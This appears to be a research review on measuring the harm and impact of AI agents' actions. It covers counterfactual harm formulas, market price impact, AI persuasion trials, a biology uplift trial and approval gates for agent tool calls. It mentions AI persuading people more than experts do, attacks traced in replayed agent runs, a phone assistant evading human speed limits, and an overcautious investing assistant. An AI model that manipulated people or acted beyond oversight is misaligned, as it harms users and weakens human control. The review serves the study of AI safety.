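Here a is the agent's action, x is the context, y is the outcome, and U is the affected person's utility function, which scores how well off they are. ā is a *default action*, which serves the same purpose as the null action in an impact measure. Y_ā is the outcome the default action would have produced, and the sum runs over every value y* it might have taken. The max counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

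Richens and colleagues apply it to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, because half of those treatment 1 doesn't cure recover on their own. The table below assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have lived and patients who would have died.

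| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

Let U be 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, and let the default be no treatment. If a patient dies after treatment 2, there was a 50% chance that they would have lived without it, so h = 0.5. Treatment 2 has a 20% death rate, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Nobody dies because of treatment 1, so its expected harm is 0. The expected benefit is 0.4 for treatment 2 and 0.3 for treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is the improvement over the untreated recovery rate.

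The two treatments therefore score the same if the agent's objective counts only recovery. Richens and colleagues break the tie by maximising U − λh, where h is harm and λ sets how heavily it counts. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. This objective has the same form as the one that penalises impact, with h in place of R.

They also tried it on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from pooled trial data. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most on average, a lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and reduced the improvement by only 2%. The figures come from calculations with the model, and nobody tested the new doses on patients.

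Comparing against the default action also separates an agent's effects from events it did not cause. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can multiply it by up to 20. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies it by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that dislikes risk shrinks or cancels the investment and ignores a trade that would certainly earn her an extra $10, because it treats ordinary market swings as a reason to withdraw. An assistant that dislikes causing harm never reduces her expected return.

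Outcome statistics alone aren't enough to calculate the harm. In a trial of treatment 2, 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients would recover. The treatment might kill only patients who would have died anyway, with an expected harm of 0, or only patients who would have lived, with an expected harm of 0.2. The recovery rates are consistent with both. To tell which is true, the designer needs a causal model of how the treatment works.

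### Harm when something else would have happened anyway

The counterfactual account has trouble when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so a simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise implies that the heart attack did him no harm. One philosopher quoted in the paper considers harm such a "Frankensteinian jumble" that he would replace the concept with others.

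Their own definition has two conditions:

- The person's actual outcome is worse than a *default utility*, a level of welfare that serves as the standard.
- The action, instead of some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The second condition uses a definition of cause that can keep some facts as they actually were while changing the action. In the earlier case of two agents ordered to delete the same customer folder, the second agent deletes nothing. Beckers and colleagues' method holds that fact fixed and removes the first agent's deletion. The folder then survives, so the first agent caused its loss, whereas a comparison with inaction gave both agents a score of zero.

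The default utility is meant to distinguish harming someone from failing to help them, so the same act can count as harm under one default but not another. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, Robin has more reason to complain if Batman stops. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues think that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

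For *strict* harm, they also require that the alternative would not have turned out even worse. Their example is a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence because it would otherwise hit a stationary car. The passenger, Bob, has a utility of 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car and 1 if he is uninjured. If the car's only options are to hit the fence or do nothing, it harms Bob but does not strictly harm him. Bob claims that he would have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that option to the model turns the harm into strict harm. The definition doesn't determine which model to use, but it makes clear that the disagreement is about which options the model should include.

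This version gives only a yes or no. The same three researchers propose a way to measure the amount in *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

The two groups disagree about whether a default action or a default utility is better. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm according to the formula, because the doctor took that action. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, although by accident. Richens and colleagues object that using a default utility can lead to false findings of harm, and that the causal condition is impractical to check for models with continuous quantities such as doses.

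Richens and colleagues can handle backups with a second version of their formula, which ignores some causal routes from the action to the outcome, but the modeller has to choose which ones. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from stealing $2. In another, she shoots him painlessly to spare him a death by torture. The causal models are identical, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, and many would deny that she did in the second. A formula that uses only the causal model and the utilities can't give different answers for the two cases.

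### The view of welfare behind each definition

Both definitions distinguish actions that physical measures could not. Deleting the only copy of a customer's records makes the customer worse off, while deleting old screenshots usually makes nobody worse off. A cancer cure scores little or no harm if everyone it affects is at least as well off as before. But these distinctions depend on a utility function that the designer has to supply.

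Whether the cruel message harms the woman with memory loss depends on the choice of utility function U. It harms her every evening if U depends on how she feels at the time, but does no harm if U depends on what she remembers the next morning. A philosopher who thinks that people are better off when their wishes come true would need to know what she wanted before her illness. Neither definition of harm can be used to decide which of these views is right.

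The definitions need different amounts of detail about what people value. The formula of Richens and colleagues uses the size of the difference in utility, so it requires a scale on which a broken leg might count as ten times worse than a bruise. Adding up harm to several people also requires a scale common to all of them. The basic definition of Beckers and colleagues only needs a ranking of the outcomes and the position of the default within it. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about the default, for example when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain.

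Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, try to find a view of welfare that most people could accept. They start from the *capabilities approach* of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which assesses welfare by what people are able to do and be. Its categories include bodily health, a healthy environment and the freedom to associate with others. For a particular AI system, Jenkins and Nericcio select the capabilities that matter in its field, choose a metric for each and record the results on a "Human Impact Scorecard".

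This resembles a measure of options, except that someone has decided in advance which options are valuable. One of their cases is a hospital choosing between two systems that screen diabetic patients for eye disease. Suppose that, for every 1,000 scans, system A misses 5 cases and raises 20 false alarms, while system B misses 10 and raises 5. System A does less damage if a missed case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. A scorecard can list both kinds of error without comparing how bad they are, but the hospital has to make that comparison to choose a system.

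Jenkins and Nericcio evaluate whole systems, where results accumulate over many patients. They acknowledge that assessment gets harder as the field gets broader and its values become more contested. Even in medicine, which has fairly clear aims, they would narrow the question to something like one type of skin cancer. An office agent works in a much broader field, and might send emails about contracts, holidays and redundancies within an hour.

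### Learning what people care about

A designer could, instead of specifying a utility function by hand, have the agent learn one, or at least learn weights for different states, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested for relative reachability. A folder of customer records could then count for more than a folder of screenshots, even if each is the only copy.

People's choices are one source of information about what they value. In the example of the robot and the vase, the detour takes two seconds longer than the direct path. If the owner always takes the detour, keeping the vase whole is worth at least two seconds to them. This is only a lower bound, because the owner might also have accepted a detour of two minutes. People also make mistakes, and an agent will face many choices that people have never had to make.

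Richens and colleagues prove a limit on this approach. Their theorem covers any objective that scores only actions, contexts and outcomes, including the usual reward models learned from human feedback. For any such objective, under mild assumptions about the user's preferences, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can lead an agent maximising it to do needless harm, even if the agent retrains.

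Suppose that doctors dislike treatment 2, so their feedback teaches an agent to subtract extra points when a patient dies after receiving it. The agent correctly prefers treatment 1. Manufacturers then change both drugs, so that treatment 1 kills 20% of patients and cures the rest, while treatment 2 has the effects that treatment 1 used to have. Both recovery rates remain at 80%, but the agent still subtracts the extra points for treatment 2, so it chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful drug. The theorem doesn't establish how often such changes occur, and the doctors could give new feedback. An agent that used the formula for harm would switch to treatment 2 without new feedback, provided that it had the right causal model.

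A robot can also infer what people want, without being told, from the state in which they keep the world. Suppose it finds an intact vase on the floor of a busy corridor. The vase would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long if nobody cared about it, and a 90% chance if people took care to avoid it. If the robot initially considered these two possibilities equally likely, it should now be 90% sure that people want the vase intact.

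This works only for things that would have changed if people had neglected them. A customer folder that nobody has opened for three years would still be on the disk whether or not anyone valued it, because storage is cheap and files don't wear out. Its survival is therefore almost no evidence about action B. The agent also has to know what people are able to change. Cancer has persisted because people could not cure it, and an agent that mistook this for a preference would protect the disease.

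Learning the weights makes the measure depend on people's values, which Turner wanted to avoid in 2018. If the agent fails to learn that people care about something, both its reward and its penalty for side effects may omit that thing. Learning them is still easier than learning everything people value, because the agent doesn't have to work out which future would be best. Rough weights may also be enough, as long as they err on the high side.

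How much the designer still gains depends on the kind of impact. An asteroid strike would ruin almost everyone's plans, so a measure can detect that kind of impact with hardly any information about values. For the folder and the email, the score comes almost entirely from the weights, and an agent that has learned nothing about the customer has no reason to weight the records more heavily than the screenshots.

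## Where has the impact of non-physical actions been measured?

Researchers have measured some effects of trades, messages and instructions, even though these effects don't come from the energy the actions deliver. In each case, they chose one outcome, such as a price or an answer to a survey question, and observed it many times. They didn't have to decide how much every possible effect matters, but their measurements cover only the outcome they chose.

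### The price impact of a trade

Someone who buys a large number of shares tends to push the price up, and someone who sells them tends to push it down. The average size of this move is the *price impact*. Large investors usually split a big order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole order a *metaorder*. Its price impact roughly follows the *square-root law*:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the volume that the whole market trades in a day, σ is the stock's daily volatility (roughly how far its price moves in a day), and Y is a constant close to 1.

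Suppose an agent buys 1% of a stock's daily volume, and the daily volatility is 2%. With Y = 1, the price moves by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, so a $100 share rises by about 20 cents. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, by 0.4%.

This formula is almost as convenient as kinetic energy is for collisions, because the agent can estimate V and σ before it trades and a designer can turn the formula into a cap. To keep the impact below 0.1%, the agent must buy less than (0.1/2)² = 0.25% of the daily volume. However, the agent has to identify which trades belong to the same order. If it splits the 1% order into 100 equal parts and scores them separately, each part scores 0.02% and the total is 2%, ten times the 0.2% for the whole order.

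*On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) describes the baseline as the price that "would have prevailed had the investor not traded". Nobody can observe that price, so researchers record how far the price moves during each metaorder, count a move in the order's direction as positive, and average over many orders. Unrelated news is as likely to push the price one way as the other, so its effect mostly cancels out.

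The averaging needs many orders. If the 1% order takes all day, unrelated price moves of about 2% obscure its impact of 0.2%. With 400 such orders, the typical error in the average is still 0.1%, which is barely small enough to distinguish the impact from zero. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports on about 1,000 metaorders in one US stock. The law raises Q/V to the power of ½, but those data fit any exponent from 0.32 to 0.66. With Y = 1, that range puts the impact of the 1% order anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.46%.

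*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) used far more data, covering the orders of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. Sato and Kanazawa treated consecutive market orders by the same trader, in the same direction and on the same day, as one metaorder. For example, a trader who bought 10, 10, 1 and 5 shares and then started selling had a buy metaorder of 26 shares.

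Sato and Kanazawa kept only stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders, which gave them 2,299 measurements of the exponent. Some stocks count twice because the exchange reassigned the account identifiers in 2015. The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To find out whether stocks really differed, they simulated prices that follow the law with an exponent of exactly ½. The simulation also gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so nearly all the variation between stocks could be noise. The average exponent for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493.

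The constant Y averaged 0.842 across stocks. Sato and Kanazawa define daily volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, so anyone who uses their constant has to use the same definition.

### Disputes about the square-root law

Earlier studies, many of them based on one investment firm's private records, found exponents from 0.4 to 0.7. Two well-known theories predict that the exponent differs between stocks, depending on how large metaorders tend to be or how many parts traders split them into. Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship, which is strong evidence against both theories, at least in Tokyo.

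Researchers also disagree about whether trading speed affects impact. The formula doesn't include how long an order takes, so filling the same order ten times as fast should move the price just as far. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) supports this, but *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) cites an earlier finding that impact depends on the order's duration and share of trading as well as its size.

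There is also no agreed explanation for the law. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) contrasts the view that prices move because orders reveal what traders know with the view that the market reacts statistically to the flow of orders, and information plays little role. The difference affects the baseline. If a fund buys because it has correctly predicted good news, the price would have risen anyway once the news came out, so that part of the rise is not an effect of the order.

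*Generating realistic metaorders from public data* describes a test of the second reading. Its algorithm builds synthetic metaorders from public trades, so none of them as a whole reflects an investor's prediction. They still follow the square-root law, which suggests that the effect is mostly mechanical. But real people made the individual trades for their own reasons, so a trial in which somebody bought and sold at random would be better evidence.

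Julius Bonart offers another explanation, based on the fact that prices behave like a random walk. If each investor's contribution is also a random walk, its typical size grows with the square root of the number of trades. Bouchaud and colleagues, who work at a hedge fund that studies its own trades, object that this explains the spread of the impact and not its average. A random walk with no drift has an average displacement of zero, even if it typically ends far from its starting point. They argue that a square-root average would require market participants to recognise which anonymous trades belong to the same investor, and they find this implausible.

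The formula is therefore useful for predicting an average price move, even though nobody has established why it works. It doesn't measure whether the move is harmful. A rise of 0.2% is good for people who already own the shares and bad for people about to buy them.

### Persuasion experiments

Researchers can measure the impact of a message, which has no price, by asking people what they think before and after receiving it. Earlier experiments found that AI chatbots can change how people intend to vote and whether they believe conspiracy theories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four randomised experiments with 6,923 online participants.

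In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Participants then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved the ratings than the non-political chat did.

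| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

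The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

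Counting claims therefore predicts the effect of these messages fairly well, which counting bits couldn't do for action C. This works because the conversations were alike in most other ways. But counting claims can't distinguish "Contract approved" from "Contract rejected", because each contains one claim.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour, because earlier research had found that an AI's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on what people do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

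Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments rerated the policies, typically after ten months. In the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

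### Instructions for laboratory novices

Instructions can also enable people to do something they couldn't do before. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human help on tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose these tasks because of concerns that AI could help untrained people misuse biology.

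The main outcome was finishing three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) did so. With only nine successes, this is weak evidence in either direction. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

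The results differ slightly for outcomes that more people achieved. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished.

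Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power depends on the probability that they would achieve a goal if they pursued it. The trial estimated this probability for only a few goals, by having people pursue them.

The result depends on the baseline, which was internet access. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. If the comparison group had worked without any reference material, the models would probably have looked much more useful.

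The trial also shows how unreliable forecasts of impact can be. In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. A measure based on those forecasts would have shown a gain of 15 percentage points from the models, but the trial found a loss of 1.4 points.

The models date from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials and set the steps as separate tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone could have completed a whole project alone.

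### Conditions for measuring a non-physical effect

| Action | Outcome | Comparison | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trade | Share price | Price before the order, averaged over purchases and sales | Over 100,000 per stock |
| Political conversation | Agreement from 0 to 100 | Chat about another subject | 16,088 conversations |
| Appeal for donations | Pence given | Chat about another subject | 2,888 people |
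| Access to language models | Finishing three tasks | Internet only | 153 people |

Everyone involved could agree on what the outcome was, even if they valued it differently. For example, a buyer and a seller want the share price to move in opposite directions, but both see the same price. Repetition averages out other influences on the outcome, though the laboratory trial had too little of it to do so. The comparison shows, at least on average, what would have happened without the action. It is weakest for trades, because nobody assigned them at random.

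A company could meet these conditions for some of its email. Suppose an agent sends payment reminders to a random 5,000 of 10,000 customers who owe money. If those customers pay after an average of 20 days and the others after 26, the reminders bring payment forward by an average of six days.

The same method would be much harder to use for action C. Contracts differ, and so do the effects people care about, which might include production, cash or the supplier's trust. The company also couldn't send "Contract approved" to a random half of its suppliers, because false approvals would cause the losses it was trying to measure.

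### Average effects and single emails

Even a precise average is little help in predicting what one action will do. In the trading example, the order pushes the price up by 0.2%, while unrelated events move it by about 2% either way. If those moves follow a bell curve, the price still has a 46% chance of falling on the day the agent buys.

The effect itself can differ from case to case, so more data would not fix this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI. An average effect of 13 points could mean that everyone moves by 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 move by 100 points and the rest do not move.

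The supplier from the earlier example starts production once it is at least 80% sure of the contract. Suppose a company has 300 such suppliers. Before the email arrives, 100 of them think approval is 10% likely, 100 think it is 50% likely, and 100 think it is 90% likely. The email, which says "Contract approved," makes only the middle group start production. A perfect trial would therefore find that the email starts a third of a production run per supplier on average, even though its effect on any one supplier is either a whole run or nothing.

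A designer could calculate a separate average for each group, but would need to know what each supplier believes. Dividing the cases also leaves fewer in each group. There may be only one email with a given history, recipient and contract.

An average doesn't show whether losses come from rare disasters, and a trial can miss those disasters entirely. Suppose one email in 10,000 leads to a loss of $1 million and the rest do no damage. The average loss is $100 per email, but a trial of 1,000 emails has a 90% chance of including no disaster, which would make the estimated loss zero.

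### Consequences after the measurement ends

Researchers usually stop measuring price impact when the metaorder ends, which is when the impact tends to be greatest. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, the impact then shrinks, and for orders that carry no information it ends up close to zero. Meanwhile, unrelated price moves typically add up to about 10% after 25 trading days, five times the daily figure. Detecting an impact of 0.2% after 25 days would therefore take about 10,000 orders instead of 400, even if none of the impact had faded.

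A temporary effect can also have permanent results. If people voted the day after talking to the AI, a shift of 12.9 points could decide a close election, even though most of the shift would be gone ten months later. In the donation experiment, the follow-up measured whether people would give again, but the charity already had the money from the first round.

Some consequences affect people outside the experiment. A participant might repeat the AI's arguments to friends, or a novice might use a laboratory technique years later. The researchers did not track either. If the arguments or techniques also reached the comparison group, the two groups would become more alike, and the experiment would underestimate the AI's effect. When a message is published to everyone, there is no comparison group.

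### Exempting the message from the penalty

A designer who can't measure the impact of a message might leave it out of the impact score. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this because an impact penalty could otherwise prevent an AI from saying anything useful. The mere news that the AI had produced an answer might spread and affect economic policy or the development of other AI systems. If the AI can foresee this, every useful answer has a high impact.

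Their solution is to compare worlds that contain the same message. If the AI's switch-on signal fails, a backup system sends a random message instead. The penalty becomes

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | not X, O)|

As before, V is a complete set of values for the chosen features of the world, and X is the event that the AI is on. O is the message. The first probability describes a world in which the AI wrote O, and the second describes one in which the backup system produced the same text by chance. This would hardly ever happen, but it only has to be possible, because the second probability is calculated assuming that it did.

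Suppose the only feature is whether the supplier starts production, and the message is "Contract approved". Under the original formula, the chance of production is 95% with the AI on and 50% with it off, so R is 0.45. Under the new formula, the supplier reads the same email in both worlds, so the chance of production is 95% in both and R is 0. If the designer adds the customer folder as a second feature and the AI also deletes the folder, R rises to 0.95, because random text would not have deleted anything.

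The penalty now covers everything the AI does except what it says. Armstrong and Levinstein say this confines the risk to the output, "which can still be very dangerous". An email that tricks a clerk into paying a fraudster would receive no penalty, and neither would instructions for making a weapon. The exemption is useful only if somebody checks the message in another way before anyone acts on it.

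They also suggest comparing worlds that share a result instead of a message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the backup system would pick one at random. If the recommended stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares the world in which the AI's advice succeeded with the world in which a random pick succeeded, a 1 in 1,000 chance. The AI can make success more likely without a penalty, as long as the world otherwise looks like one in which the owners were lucky.

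This allows less than exempting the whole message, because the penalty still counts effects of the advice beyond those of an ordinary lucky pick. Like the experiments, though, it requires that people be able to name the result in advance and check whether it happened. The owners can do that for a stock price, but for "Contract approved" they would first have to decide which of the supplier's possible responses counts as success.

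## How is the impact of software agents' actions scored in practice?

Companies already let AI agents delete files, issue refunds and send email, so they need a way to decide which actions a person should approve first. An agent acts by making *tool calls*, which are requests to run a function such as `delete_file` or `send_email`. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets tool developers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. The protocol includes a warning not to trust these marks unless they come from a trusted source. Developers score calls on narrow properties, such as whether anyone can undo them, how many systems they can affect and how much money they put at risk, rather than using a general measure of impact.

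### Reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes. The idea goes back to relative reachability, but the paper assigns classes using written rules, so nobody has to calculate which states remain reachable.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
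| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, or destroys it for good | Never act alone |

A call belongs in R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. A call that matches no rule counts as R4.

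A company can lower a deletion's class from R4 to R1 by saving a copy first, as long as its software confirms that the copy was saved before the deletion runs. Saving a copy doesn't lower the class of an email to an outsider, because the recipient still knows what the message said even if the agent's mailbox is restored.

Waghmare and Sufi published a draft registry that classifies 536 real tools, with 333 in R0, 115 in R4 and 88 in the three classes between. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools Sufi rated, 75 got the same class as in the registry, 67 got a higher one and 6 a lower one. The sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole registry. But some of the differences came from assumptions that can't be checked from a tool's name, such as whether an outsider might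 notice the change, so two reviewers can reasonably put the same tool in different classes.

Engineers can test whether an undo procedure works. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the second writer's work, but a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the second writer's change. The registry had also listed saving a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, as restorable, but the documented undo lost information when the user was in the middle of combining two versions.

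The classes can also determine when an agent must stop and ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs through a gate that uses them. The gate also treats a call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular call. The gate would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguishes reading from writing. In harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a web request as a possible leak.

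Waghmare and Sufi want developers to use an action's class alongside severity and permissions. They don't claim that the class measures impact, and they note that an action someone can compensate for may still do serious harm. They argue for the classes because a written claim about recovery can be tested and corrected, as the claim about Git was.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use only four labels for tools: pure calculation, read, write and destructive. They label sending an email as destructive, like deleting a calendar event, because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. They argue that labeling takes little work, because each tool needs only one label, a flag for whether repeating the call changes anything further, and a list of the resources it reads and writes. A rule such as "confirm before any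 destructive call" then covers both a calendar and a shop. But a deletion tool has the same label whatever file it deletes, so the label cannot distinguish customer records from old screenshots.

### POLAR's links between calls

Reversibility can also be a matter of degree. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that scores it from 0 to 1. An expert first writes down how the tools in one domain relate to each other, for example that cancelling a booking compensates for making it, except for a fee, and each relation gets a score.

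| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another call exactly undoes this one | w |
| The call is reversible under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call compensates for this one, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses something up for good | 0 |
| The call has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight w, which is at most 1, records the expert's confidence in the relation. Each type of loss, such as a cancellation fee, counts as a fixed fraction. The software searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the agent's intended action and gives it the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate blocks the agent if no such sequence exists or if the sequence's score is below 0.80.

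With w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, a cancellable booking scores 0.81 and passes. If the expert had set the loss at 0.12, the booking would score 0.79 and the gate would block it. The score ignores amounts, so a $20 fee and a $2,000 fee of the same type get the same loss. Because only the lowest-scoring step counts, paying the fee ten times scores the same as paying it once.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six language models as agents. The average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, one model lost 0.24. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges there because of their outside effects, although customers can legitimately ask for both.

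In a further test, the researchers kept only the relations in which one action exactly undoes another. The airline's tools had none, so the gate blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. The airline agents may therefore have improved because the gate stopped weak ones from making changes, whether or not those changes were reversible. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

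The relations, weights and cutoff are judgements. In a log of the agents' decisions, 37% of the airline decisions included at least one option that met the 0.80 cutoff, but only 18% included one that met a cutoff of 0.85. The argument for accepting these judgements is that people can inspect them. Each refusal comes with the relation that was missing or scored too low, so an engineer can correct the entry, whereas a language model that labels an action "unsafe" provides no comparable entry to correct. The results were also fairly stable when Kang and colleagues varied the loss fractions, with the change in reward moving by at most 0.053 over 58 settings.

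### AURA-Eval's dimensions of risk

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, treat reversibility as one of six dimensions. They don't combine them into a score.

| Dimension | Less serious example | More serious example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | A scheduling error | Leaked passwords |
| Scale | One recipient | Every employee |
| Target susceptibility | An adult who knows technology well | A child |
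| System dependency | A personal draft | A template the whole company uses |
| Oversight | Someone must confirm the action | The action runs without review |
| Reversibility | A deleted file that is still recoverable | Confidential information made public |

Shang and colleagues tested whether agents detect when a situation becomes more dangerous. They rewrote 157 records of agents at work, changing one dimension at a time. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original record and an intensive-care monitor in the new version. The researchers then asked 20 language models what they would do next, and a panel of other models judged whether each answer was safe.

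Among cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, 52.3% became unsafe when no one had a chance to review the action. A review can stop a deletion but doesn't change what the deletion does to a folder, so oversight belongs to risk, while the other five dimensions are closer to impact.

An expert still has to decide which version of a scenario is worse, but that is much easier than giving each version a number. Shang and colleagues need only the easier judgement because the two versions differ in a single respect. A developer choosing between emailing a minor mistake to every employee and leaking one person's password would need to weigh scale against intensity, and AURA-Eval provides no way to do that.

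### Blast radius

Engineers use *blast radius* to mean the set of systems that an action, or an account an attacker controls, can affect. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security for AI agents, describes how to calculate it from permissions. Each resource is a point on a graph, a link joins two points wherever access to one gives access to the other, and the blast radius is everything the agent can reach.

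Suppose an agent can open a customer folder, a mail account and a file of passwords, and the passwords open a backup server and the payroll database. Its blast radius, the number of resources it can reach, is five. If the company takes away the password file, the radius falls to two. Counting resources doesn't require anyone to judge how much payroll matters, and two engineers with the same list of permissions would get the same answer.

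The calculation works less well for single actions. It gives the limit of what the agent could reach, which is the same whether the agent is about to delete the customer folder or rename a file in it. It also leaves out anything the agent has no permission to access. An email from the agent saying "Contract approved" can cause a supplier's factory to start work, even though the factory is not in the graph.

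Shi and colleagues use blast radius as one part of a single score:

R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Each part of the risk score R is rated from low to high risk, with scope measuring the action's blast radius. The method divides the system's trust in the agent's information and plan by R, and lets the action run only if the result is high enough. In one example, a phone assistant tried to buy tickets by tapping the screen faster than any person could, and online services then froze its users' accounts. With trust set at 0.18 and R at 0.9, the ratio is 0.2, far below the required 1.2, so the method would block the action.

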